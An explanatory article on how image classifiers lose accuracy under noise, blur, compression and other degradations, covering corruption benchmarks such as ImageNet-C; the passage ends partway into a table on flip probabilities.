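# How image classifiers respond to noise, blur and other loss of image quality

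## What an image classifier does and how an image loses quality

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "toy poodle" for a photograph, or "disease" or "no disease" for an eye scan. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune using pictures with known labels. Those pictures tend to be clear, but pictures in everyday use are often worse because a camera shakes, a room is dark, a phone shrinks the file before sending it, or a clinic uses an older scanner.

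Degradation is any loss of image quality from acquisition, processing, storage or transmission. It can change the classifier's label even when a person can still easily recognise the picture, so accuracy on clear pictures is an unreliable guide to accuracy in use. Researchers mostly study the problem with corruptions, which are simulated degradations. They take test images with known labels, add noise or blur at a set strength (the severity), and count the classifier's errors. Simulation lets them compare the same picture with and without the damage, but several of the standard corruptions only partly resemble what real cameras produce.

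### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number usually runs from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). An image of height H and width W with C colour channels is therefore an array of H × W × C numbers, and this array is the classifier's only input. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A greyscale X-ray has only one channel, so it holds one number per pixel.

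A neural network processes the array in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron, as Dodge and Karam explain in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), computes

f(x) = φ(w·x + b)

where x holds the neuron's inputs, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and φ is a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative results with zero. If a neuron took the whole picture as its input it would need 150,528 weights, and a layer of such neurons would be impractically large. Convolutional networks avoid the cost by giving each neuron a small window of the picture and making many neurons share one set of weights. The effect is the same as sliding a single small filter across the image, an operation called convolution. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels on a colour image needs only 27 weights.

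If one row of a greyscale image has the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200, a filter that subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour outputs 0, 0, 190, 0, 0. The output is large at the edge between the dark and bright areas and zero elsewhere. A trained network has many such filters, and later layers combine their outputs into responses to larger, more complex shapes. Between convolutions, a max-pooling step often keeps only the largest response in each window of, say, 2 by 2. Pooling gives some protection against noise in the filter responses and lets the next layer's filters cover more of the picture without being larger.

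*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches of P by P pixels. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives 196. Each patch becomes a list of 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix and combines with a code for the patch's position. In each layer, self-attention then updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. An extra list, the class token, goes through the same layers, and the network computes the class scores from its final state. A convolutional layer is built to work on neighbouring pixels, and shifting the picture shifts its responses by the same amount. A vision transformer has much less of this structure built in and has to learn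 most spatial relations from training data.

Both kinds of network end with one raw score per class, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The class with the largest value is the classifier's answer, and that value is its confidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.84 are right 84% of the time. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and it has to be measured. Softmax also has no output for "too blurred to tell", because the values add up to one for any input and the class with the largest value is still the answer.

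Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the probability assigned to the correct class shrinks (usually −log p, where p is that probability). It works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the loss, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of the research on degradation, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. The usual score on it is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the class the network rates most probable is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five most probable, which is fairer when a photograph contains several objects.

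### Noise

Some noise comes from light itself. Each pixel of a camera sensor converts incoming photons into electrons, and Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, write the sensor's output as

D = K·I + N

where I is the number of electrons released by the light, K is the amplification and N is the sum of all noise. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures of the same scene give different counts. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore varies by about 100 between exposures, or 1%, while a pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. This is shot noise. Even a perfect sensor would have it, and it explains why dark pictures look grainy.

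The electronics add the rest of the noise. Heat releases electrons in the sensor even without light. This dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming, according to *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (Konnik and Welsh, 2014). Amplifiers add random error, and rounding the voltage to a whole number adds a little more. Engineers group most of these sources as read noise, which does not depend on the brightness of the scene.

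The standard simulation reduces all this to Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a bell curve for every number in the array:

x′ = x + n, with n ~ N(0, σ²)

followed by clipping, so that no value leaves the range 0 to 255. The simplification is reasonable in good light, because a Poisson distribution comes close to a Gaussian one above about 1,000 photons. It is weakest in the dark, where noise matters most. There Wei and colleagues found that extreme values of read noise are more common than a bell curve allows, that whole rows of pixels shift together and form stripes, and that the average error differs between colours and tints the picture.

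Shot noise has its own simulation. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

x′ = Poisson(c·x) / c

where c is the average photon count of a fully white pixel. A smaller c means a darker scene and stronger noise. The software library yamle contains a copy of the code for ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted test images, and in that copy c falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5 for images of ordinary size. At c = 3 even a white pixel varies by 58% of its value. The same code sets σ for Gaussian noise between 0.08 and 0.38, or roughly 20 to 97 on the scale of 0 to 255.

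Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise in its black-and-white form, changes some pixel values to 0 or 255 and leaves most pixels unchanged. Each value has probability p of being changed. Bit errors can cause this noise.

### Blur, resolution, compression and contrast

Blur is a convolution too, with weights that the lens or the motion of the camera determines:

x′(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

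The sum runs over a small window. The grid of weights k, called the kernel, is positive and adds up to one, so each pixel becomes a weighted average of the pixels in its window. In a Gaussian kernel the weights fall off with distance in proportion to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²), so a larger σ means a stronger blur. In the row of pixels above, averaging with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 into 10, 10, 57.5, 152.5, 200, 200 (assuming the pixels just beyond each end have the same value as the end pixel). The overall brightness stays the same, but the change from dark to light is more gradual, and the edge filter's largest response drops from 190 to 95.

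Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across an image. Edges and fine texture have high frequencies, and broad shading has low ones. Blur weakens high frequencies most, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies. Blur can come from a lens out of focus, a moving camera, or a camera that approaches its subject during the exposure. Each cause has a kernel of a different shape, and *Real-ESRGAN* (2021), a paper on restoring damaged images, cautions that Gaussian kernels may be a poor approximation to the blur of real cameras. Collecting more light reduces noise but can add blur, because a longer exposure smears anything that moves and a wider aperture narrows the range of distances in focus.

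Downsampling lowers an image's resolution by replacing each block of s by s pixels with a single value. At s = 4, one-sixteenth of the values remain. Enlarging the small image to its original size restores the number of pixels but none of the lost detail, and the simplest way to do this produces the visible squares known as pixelation.

JPEG compression discards detail on purpose, to make files smaller. The software divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from flat to rapidly alternating. It then rounds the strength a of each pattern to a multiple of a step size Q:

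a′ = Q · round(a/Q)

A pattern weaker than half its rounding step rounds to zero and disappears. Lowering the quality setting q, a number up to 100, makes the steps larger, and the usual tables give high frequencies larger steps than low ones. Rounding treats each block separately, so neighbouring blocks no longer match at their borders, and strong compression leaves a visible grid of squares.

For a change of contrast, Dodge and Karam blend the picture with a uniform grey g:

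x′ = αx + (1 − α)g

Contrast can be lowered by mixing an image with uniform grey, where α is the image's share of the mix. At α = 1 the image is unchanged, and at α = 0 only grey remains. Poor lighting lowers contrast in a similar way. Unlike blur, a loss of contrast is nearly reversible, because subtracting the grey and dividing by α restores the original, except for detail lost to rounding. At α = 0.1 the 256 brightness levels shrink to about 26, and stretching the contrast afterwards can't separate levels that have merged.

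Real images often suffer several of these at once. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) uses a common formula for the whole chain, here with x for the clear image and Rₛ for downsampling by a factor s:

x′ = JPEG_q( Rₛ(x ∗ k) + n )

When a photograph is taken, the lens blurs the image, the sensor samples it and adds noise, and the software compresses the noisy result. The order matters because blurring an image after noise is added would partly average the noise away. Most corruption tests apply these steps one at a time, which makes their effects easier to separate but leaves combinations untested.

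### Measuring the damage to the image

Two scores compare a degraded image with its original. The older one starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and expresses it on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 25, the mean squared error (MSE) is 25² = 625. Dividing 255² = 65,025 by 625 gives 104, and ten times the base-10 logarithm of 104 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 20.2 decibels. A higher PSNR means less error. Doubling the standard deviation to 50 quadruples the MSE and lowers the PSNR by about 6 decibels. Clipping raises the actual PSNR slightly because it reduces the largest errors.

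PSNR ignores how the errors are arranged. The structural similarity index, SSIM, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, developed to match human judgement more closely, compares small windows of the two images:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which measures whether the brightness of their pixels varies together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable, by convention (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. The final score is the average over all windows. It can range from −1 to 1, where 1 means the images are identical, and negative values are very rare.

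The same noise of standard deviation 25 shows how the scores differ. It leaves the average brightness of a window roughly unchanged, adds 625 to the variance and does not affect the covariance. In a strongly textured window, with a standard deviation of 50, the SSIM is about (5,000 + 58.5)/(5,625 + 58.5) = 0.89. In a smooth window, with a standard deviation of 5, it is about (50 + 58.5)/(675 + 58.5) = 0.15. The PSNR is 20.2 decibels in both. The difference in SSIM agrees with experience, as grain is far more visible on a clear sky than on gravel.

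Wang and colleagues illustrated this by altering a photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. The SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform change of brightness, 0.92 after a contrast stretch, 0.77 with salt-and-pepper noise, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after JPEG compression. However, SSIM values from different papers may not be comparable. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared public implementations and found differences in window shape, rescaling and border handling that change the results.

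Both scores measure how closely an image matches its original, and SSIM is designed to reflect how human viewers see the difference. Neither takes a classifier into account, and two images with equal scores may have lost quite different information about the object. Both scores also require the undamaged original, which is available in a laboratory test but not when a clinic receives a blurred scan.

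### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" has at least three meanings for image classifiers, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give each a formula based on the classifier's answers. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for image x, and let y be the correct label. Ordinary accuracy is P( f(x) = y ), the probability of a correct answer for an image drawn at random from the test population.

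Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over a set of corruptions c, weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

mean over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Perturbation robustness concerns stability. A perturbation ε is a small change that leaves the content and the correct label as they were, such as a shift by one pixel, and the quantity of interest is how often the answer survives it:

mean over ε of P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) )

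This formula does not include the correct label y, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable even though it is almost always wrong. Stability is therefore useful only when the classifier is also accurate.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case:

min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size, and b is a small limit on that size. Size can mean the largest change to any single value (p = ∞) or the straight-line distance between the original and changed pixel arrays (p = 2). An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has searched for because it makes a particular classifier err. Taken literally, the formula applies the same δ to every image. Attackers usually tailor δ to each image, and the corresponding measure is the probability that the classifier is correct for every δ within the limit. This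 probability cannot be higher than the formula's value.

Worst-case accuracy is a much harder standard than average accuracy. If a corruption always stays within the limit b, average accuracy under it is at least as high as the worst-case accuracy and can be much higher, because a random change may almost never point in the harmful direction that a search would find. High accuracy under random noise is therefore no evidence that a classifier is safe against an attacker. A guarantee within a tiny b also doesn't cover heavy blur, which changes the image by much more than b.

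### Accuracy in the clinic

Medical tests need other measures, because disease is often rare and the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 90% accurate and useless. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the classifier clears:

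sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

A classifier that flags 90 of 100 sick patients and clears 720 of 900 healthy ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Both figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier counts an image as diseased. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

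The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

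AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when degraded images reduce sensitivity. If blur lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but some patients with the disease now score below the threshold the clinic set using clear images and go home untreated.

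## How accuracy falls as noise, blur and compression increase

As a degradation gets stronger, a classifier's accuracy falls from its level on clear images to near chance once nothing of the object remains visible. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, chance is 0.1%. In some cases accuracy stays flat at first and then drops, and in others it falls from the first step.

### An early set of curves

In 2016 Dodge and Karam measured such curves for four convolutional networks with between 7 million and 138 million weights. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and degraded them in five ways, one at a time. They raised the standard deviation of Gaussian noise from 10 to 100, on a scale of 0 to 255, and that of Gaussian blur from 1 to 9 pixels. They lowered JPEG quality from 20 to 2, because initial trials had found no significant loss of accuracy between 100 and 20. For JPEG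 2000, a newer compression format, they lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 40 to 20 decibels. They also reduced contrast in steps of a tenth until only grey was left.

All four networks that Dodge and Karam tested lost much of their accuracy under moderate blur. Noise had a similar effect. At a standard deviation of 90, accuracy averaged less than 20%, although Dodge and Karam considered the pictures still easy for a person to recognise. The two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, declined more slowly under noise than the shallower two. Compression had little effect until JPEG quality fell below 10 or the PSNR of the JPEG 2000 images fell below 30 decibels. The networks also tolerated a considerable loss of contrast.

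Dodge and Karam concluded that networks are sensitive to blur and noise but resilient to compression. That contrast depends partly on the ranges they chose. The weakest noise they tested, with a standard deviation of 10, already gives a PSNR of about 28 decibels, and the strongest gives about 8. The JPEG 2000 images went no lower than 20 decibels. The noise test therefore began at roughly the pixel error where JPEG 2000 was starting to reduce accuracy, and continued to much larger errors.

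### The shape of the decline

Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021), in *AQuA*, degraded ImageNet pictures step by step and found that a classifier's accuracy fell almost linearly as motion blur or defocus increased, beginning at slight levels. Modest changes in brightness in either direction had little effect, but accuracy dropped abruptly once the brightness index passed 1.25, where 1 is the original picture. Paul and colleagues saw similar trends in four other classifiers.

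Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a general shape for the decline under Gaussian noise. They fit the error with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve:

y = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(x − c)))

Here x is the strength of the noise and y is the error as a multiple of the error on clean inputs. The constants d and a are the lower and upper limits of the curve, b sets its steepness, and c is the point where it rises fastest. Error stays nearly flat at first, then climbs quickly, and levels off when noise dominates the input. For 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with noise added to every pixel, the fitted error doubled at a noise strength of 0.15 and rose fastest at 0.40. The curve's upper limit was about 31 times the clean error.

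The fit is very close, but it is weak evidence about photographs because the digits are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and the network was small and had no convolutions. Any error measure with a maximum has to level off eventually. The flat start is not universal, since it disappeared when Levene and Harris added noise to most or all of the values in a table of breast cancer cell measurements.

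Their error measure, the Brier score, also differs from accuracy. It is the squared error of the class probabilities, so it can rise while accuracy stays the same. If confidence in the correct class drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the rest goes to one other class, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, but the answer is still correct.

### How ImageNet-C turns curves into scores

Accuracy curves are hard to compare when each research group picks its own images and corruption strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich standardized both in ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Where possible, the software varies the corruption between images, for example by giving each one a different fog pattern. It saves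 every result as a lightly compressed JPEG, so even the images with Gaussian noise are also slightly compressed.

The test is meant to measure how well a classifier works on types of damage it has not seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 types and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They supply four extra types, including speckle noise and spatter, for tuning. A companion set, ImageNet-P, tests whether a classifier's predictions stay stable when an image changes very slightly.

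Let E(f, s, c) be the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption type c at severity s. The corruption error divides the classifier's total over the five severities by the total for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, since AlexNet averages 92.3% error under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. Another reference network would also work. Papers usually multiply each ratio by 100. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 resulting values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

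A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by counting only the rise in error:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

The brackets mean that the clean error is subtracted at each of the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without them, so it could also be read as subtracting the clean error only once, after the sum. Their published results show that the first reading is correct. Under JPEG compression, AlexNet's error averages 60.7%, which is 17.2 points above its clean error of 43.5%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, has a corruption error of 77 for JPEG, so its error averages 0.77 × 60.7 = 46.7%. That is 22.8 points above its clean error of 23.9%, and 22.8/17.2 is about 1.33, or 133%, which matches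 the published 132 apart from rounding. Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 81.

### Why ResNet-50 scores both 76.7 and 105.0

The table lists ResNet-50's results for all 15 types. The third column of figures is the product of the first two, and the others are as published.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
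| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
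| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |

The 15 corruption errors average 76.9, while the published mCE is 76.7. The difference comes from rounding each value to a whole number. The relative values average 105.0.

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on every type of corruption, but its relative mCE is above 100 because its error rises slightly more from a lower starting point. Averaged over all the corruptions, ResNet-50's error rises by about 37 points, from 23.9% on clean images to about 61%, while AlexNet's rises by about 35 points, from 43.5% to 78.9%. ResNet-50 therefore keeps most of its initial lead of almost 20 points. The relative score is highest for elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, raising ResNet-50's error by 31 points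 and AlexNet's by 21.

Measured by the share of correct answers lost to corruption, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust than AlexNet. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly and loses 63% of those correct answers, while ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% correctly and loses about 49%. Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, which is a fair reading if robustness means percentage points lost. However, an inaccurate network has fewer points to lose. A program that guesses at random would have a relative mCE of about 0, because corruption can't make it any worse, so relative mCE means little without the clean error.

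### Architecture and size

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a range of networks, all trained without the corruptions:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
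| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Across the models up to ResNet-50, mean corruption error (mCE) mostly falls as clean error falls. But DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images and still has a lower mCE. DenseNets feed the output of each layer to many later layers, and ResNeXts run many small filters in parallel and add up the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that the extra capacity and redundancy make predictions more stable when part of the input is damaged.

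Larger networks were more robust within both families. ResNeXt-101's clean error is only 1.9 points lower than ResNeXt-50's, but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 6 points lower. Small networks built for phones did worse. A compact design called CondenseNet had an mCE of 80.8, and a more heavily pruned version had 84.6. Two networks that process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6, although their clean error of 24.6% was slightly worse than ResNet-50's. These comparisons show that clean accuracy doesn't fully determine robustness, but they are weaker evidence about the cause because the networks differ in several ways at once. Models trained on far more data have since reached much lower mCEs.

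### What the averages hide

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 combines average errors that range from 32% under changed brightness to 77% under impulse noise. The mCE gives each corruption type equal weight, however often it occurs in practice, so snow counts as much as motion blur even for an indoor camera. The divisor is smaller for easy corruptions, so one extra percentage point of error under changed brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise.

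Averaging over severities hides how error changes as the corruption gets worse. Suppose one classifier has errors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% at the five severities, and another has 25, 25, 25, 85 and 90%. Both average 50% and get the same corruption error. The second classifier is much better for a user whose pictures are only mildly degraded, but much worse for one who often has very poor pictures.

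Researchers choose which severities to test, and that choice can affect how robust a network appears. AlexNet's error under JPEG compression on ImageNet-C averages 17 percentage points above its clean error, but Dodge and Karam, who tested four networks including a copy of AlexNet, saw little loss of accuracy until JPEG quality fell below 10. Differences in the quality settings and in how each group resized the images may explain the gap. Calling a network "resistant to JPEG" can therefore mislead readers if the range of quality settings isn't given.

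Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replace the five steps with a continuous scale. They point out that a fixed setting can have opposite effects on different pictures, since the same brightening washes out a bright photograph and makes a dark one clearer. Their method draws random strengths from the whole range of each corruption and then measures the visible damage with visual information fidelity (VIF), a score of how much of the original's visual information survives. The damage is

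v = max(0, 1 − VIF)

which is 0 for an untouched image and 1 when all visual information has gone. They calculate accuracy at each value of v, fit a smooth falling curve a(v), and take the area under it:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

R is the average accuracy when every degree of visible damage counts equally. The five severities of ImageNet-C cover only a limited part of the range of visible damage. The method doesn't work for geometric changes such as rotation, because VIF can't handle them.

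Visible damage may poorly predict how much difficulty a classifier will have, though it is a sensible scale for comparing classifiers with people. Paul and colleagues compared two automatic scores of visible quality, BRISQUE and NIMA, with a classifier's confidence in the correct class. For motion blur, the rank correlation with BRISQUE was only 0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For compression, the correlation with NIMA reached 0.5. The approach of Shen and colleagues uses a different score, VIF, so these results don't directly refute it.

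### Two degradations at once

Apart from the light compression, ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, so its scores don't show how much two corruptions together reduce accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 76% on clear images, 60% with noise and 50% with blur. If the losses of 16 and 26 points add up, accuracy with both is 34%. If each corruption independently removes a fixed share of the correct answers, accuracy is 76 × (60/76) × (50/76), or about 39%. A measured accuracy well below both predictions would mean that each corruption makes the other more harmful.

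Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tested classifiers on combined perturbations of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They built 69 test sets of 500 images each. One set was clean, and most of the others combined salt-and-pepper noise with either Gaussian noise or a rotation of up to 60 degrees, applied in both orders. They summarised each classifier by its mean accuracy μ across the sets and its coefficient of variation, 100 · σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation of its accuracy across the sets. Among networks trained on clean images, VGG-19 had the highest mean (91.1%) but also the largest variation (3.98%), with accuracy ranging from 86.4% to 94.9%. AlexNet had a lower mean (85.3%) and a smaller variation (2.28%).

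Dai and Berleant publish no accuracy for individual pairs, so their results can't answer the main question of whether two degradations together do more harm than the separate losses predict. The accuracies are also surprisingly high for networks tuned on only 500 images. Two versions of ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures scored between 81.6% and 82.5% on all 69 sets. Random guessing among ten classes would give 82% if the software marked each class as a separate yes-or-no answer, because a wrong guess still gets eight of the ten right. The figures may therefore not be top-1 accuracies.

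Results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper.

### From simulated corruptions to real photographs

A good score on ImageNet-C is useful in practice only if it carries over to corruptions outside the benchmark's 15 types. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this with a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions and measured how each one shifted the responses in the last hidden layer of a trained network, averaged over many images. They then chose the ten whose shifts were furthest from those of ImageNet-C. The new types include bright sparkles, a checkerboard that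 hides parts of the picture, and patterns of concentric waves. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 would have about the same average error on both benchmarks, and it scored 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar.

Networks trained with augmentation methods meant to improve robustness lost part of their advantage on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced the error on ImageNet-C to 49.3%, but its error on ImageNet-C-bar was 56.6%, only 1.1 points better than ordinary training. AugMix, which blends several simple alterations of each training image, had almost the same error on ImageNet-C (49.2%) but kept more of its advantage on ImageNet-C-bar, with an error of 52.4%.

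The drop was specific to models that relied mainly on augmentation. Five other models had similar or lower errors on the new set. For example, error went from 38.1% on ImageNet-C to 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar for a large ResNeXt-101, and from 44.5% to 41.1% for a vision transformer. So ImageNet-C-bar is not simply a harder test. Some augmentations probably resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C closely enough to serve as training for them, even when researchers exclude the exact test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues add that the four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to reveal this.

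Both benchmarks still apply flat effects to flat pictures. In a real scene, fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a lens can focus on only part of the scene. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, include this geometry in a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. For fog they use

I = R · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

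where R is the clear pixel, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance and β is the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.1 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its own light in the image, while one 30 metres away keeps 5%. Other corruptions in the set blur near objects more than far ones when the camera moves, or cast shadows that fit the scene. Ordinary photographs come without distances, but a second network can estimate them, and Kar and colleagues used this method to apply fog and changes of focus to ImageNet.

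To make the comparison with ImageNet-C fair, "3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" adjusted each corruption that has a counterpart there until the average SSIM at each severity was the same in both, though equal SSIM doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for a classifier. Several methods for improving robustness performed much worse on the new corruptions, and the weaknesses matched those that appeared in photorealistic computer renderings. Most of these experiments tested networks that estimate distance and the orientation of surfaces, with object recognition only a side test. Because the renderings are also simulations, the agreement doesn't establish how a classifier will do on photographs degraded by a real camera.

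Studies disagree about whether robustness to simulated corruptions carries over to real ones. According to Mintun and colleagues, groups led by Hendrycks and Taori compared results on simulated and real corrupted images and reached conflicting conclusions. Mintun and colleagues did not test real photographs themselves, but they suggest that the simulated and real corruptions may have been more alike in one group's data than in the other's. If so, robustness to simulated blur should carry over to a camera's blur when the network represents the two similarly, but may not carry over to glare or a dirty lens. An ImageNet-C score alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting accuracy with a particular camera, and testing the classifier on labelled photographs from that camera is safer.

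## Why shifting an image by one pixel can change the answer

Moving an image sideways by one pixel changes a classifier's answer for a noticeable share of photographs. Small rotations and changes of scale do the same. This is more surprising than the accuracy lost to noise, blur and compression, which destroy detail, because a one-pixel shift removes almost nothing and a person would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

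### How often the answer flips

ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, measures this instability. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each of ten perturbations. In the translation sequences, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. Other sequences rotate, tilt or rescale it a little at a time, or add slight noise, blur, snow or brightness. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier's top answers differ:

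FP = [1 / (m(n − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ]

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, and j runs from 2 to n. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. In the noise sequences, each later frame is a fresh noisy copy of the original, so it is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame.

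Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's flip probabilities in full. For other networks they give the flip rate, which is the network's flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's. The figures below come from multiplying the two, except the 15.6% for ResNet-18, which is the published value.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Shift: FP (%) | Rotation: FP (%) | Tilt: FP (%) | Scale: FP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
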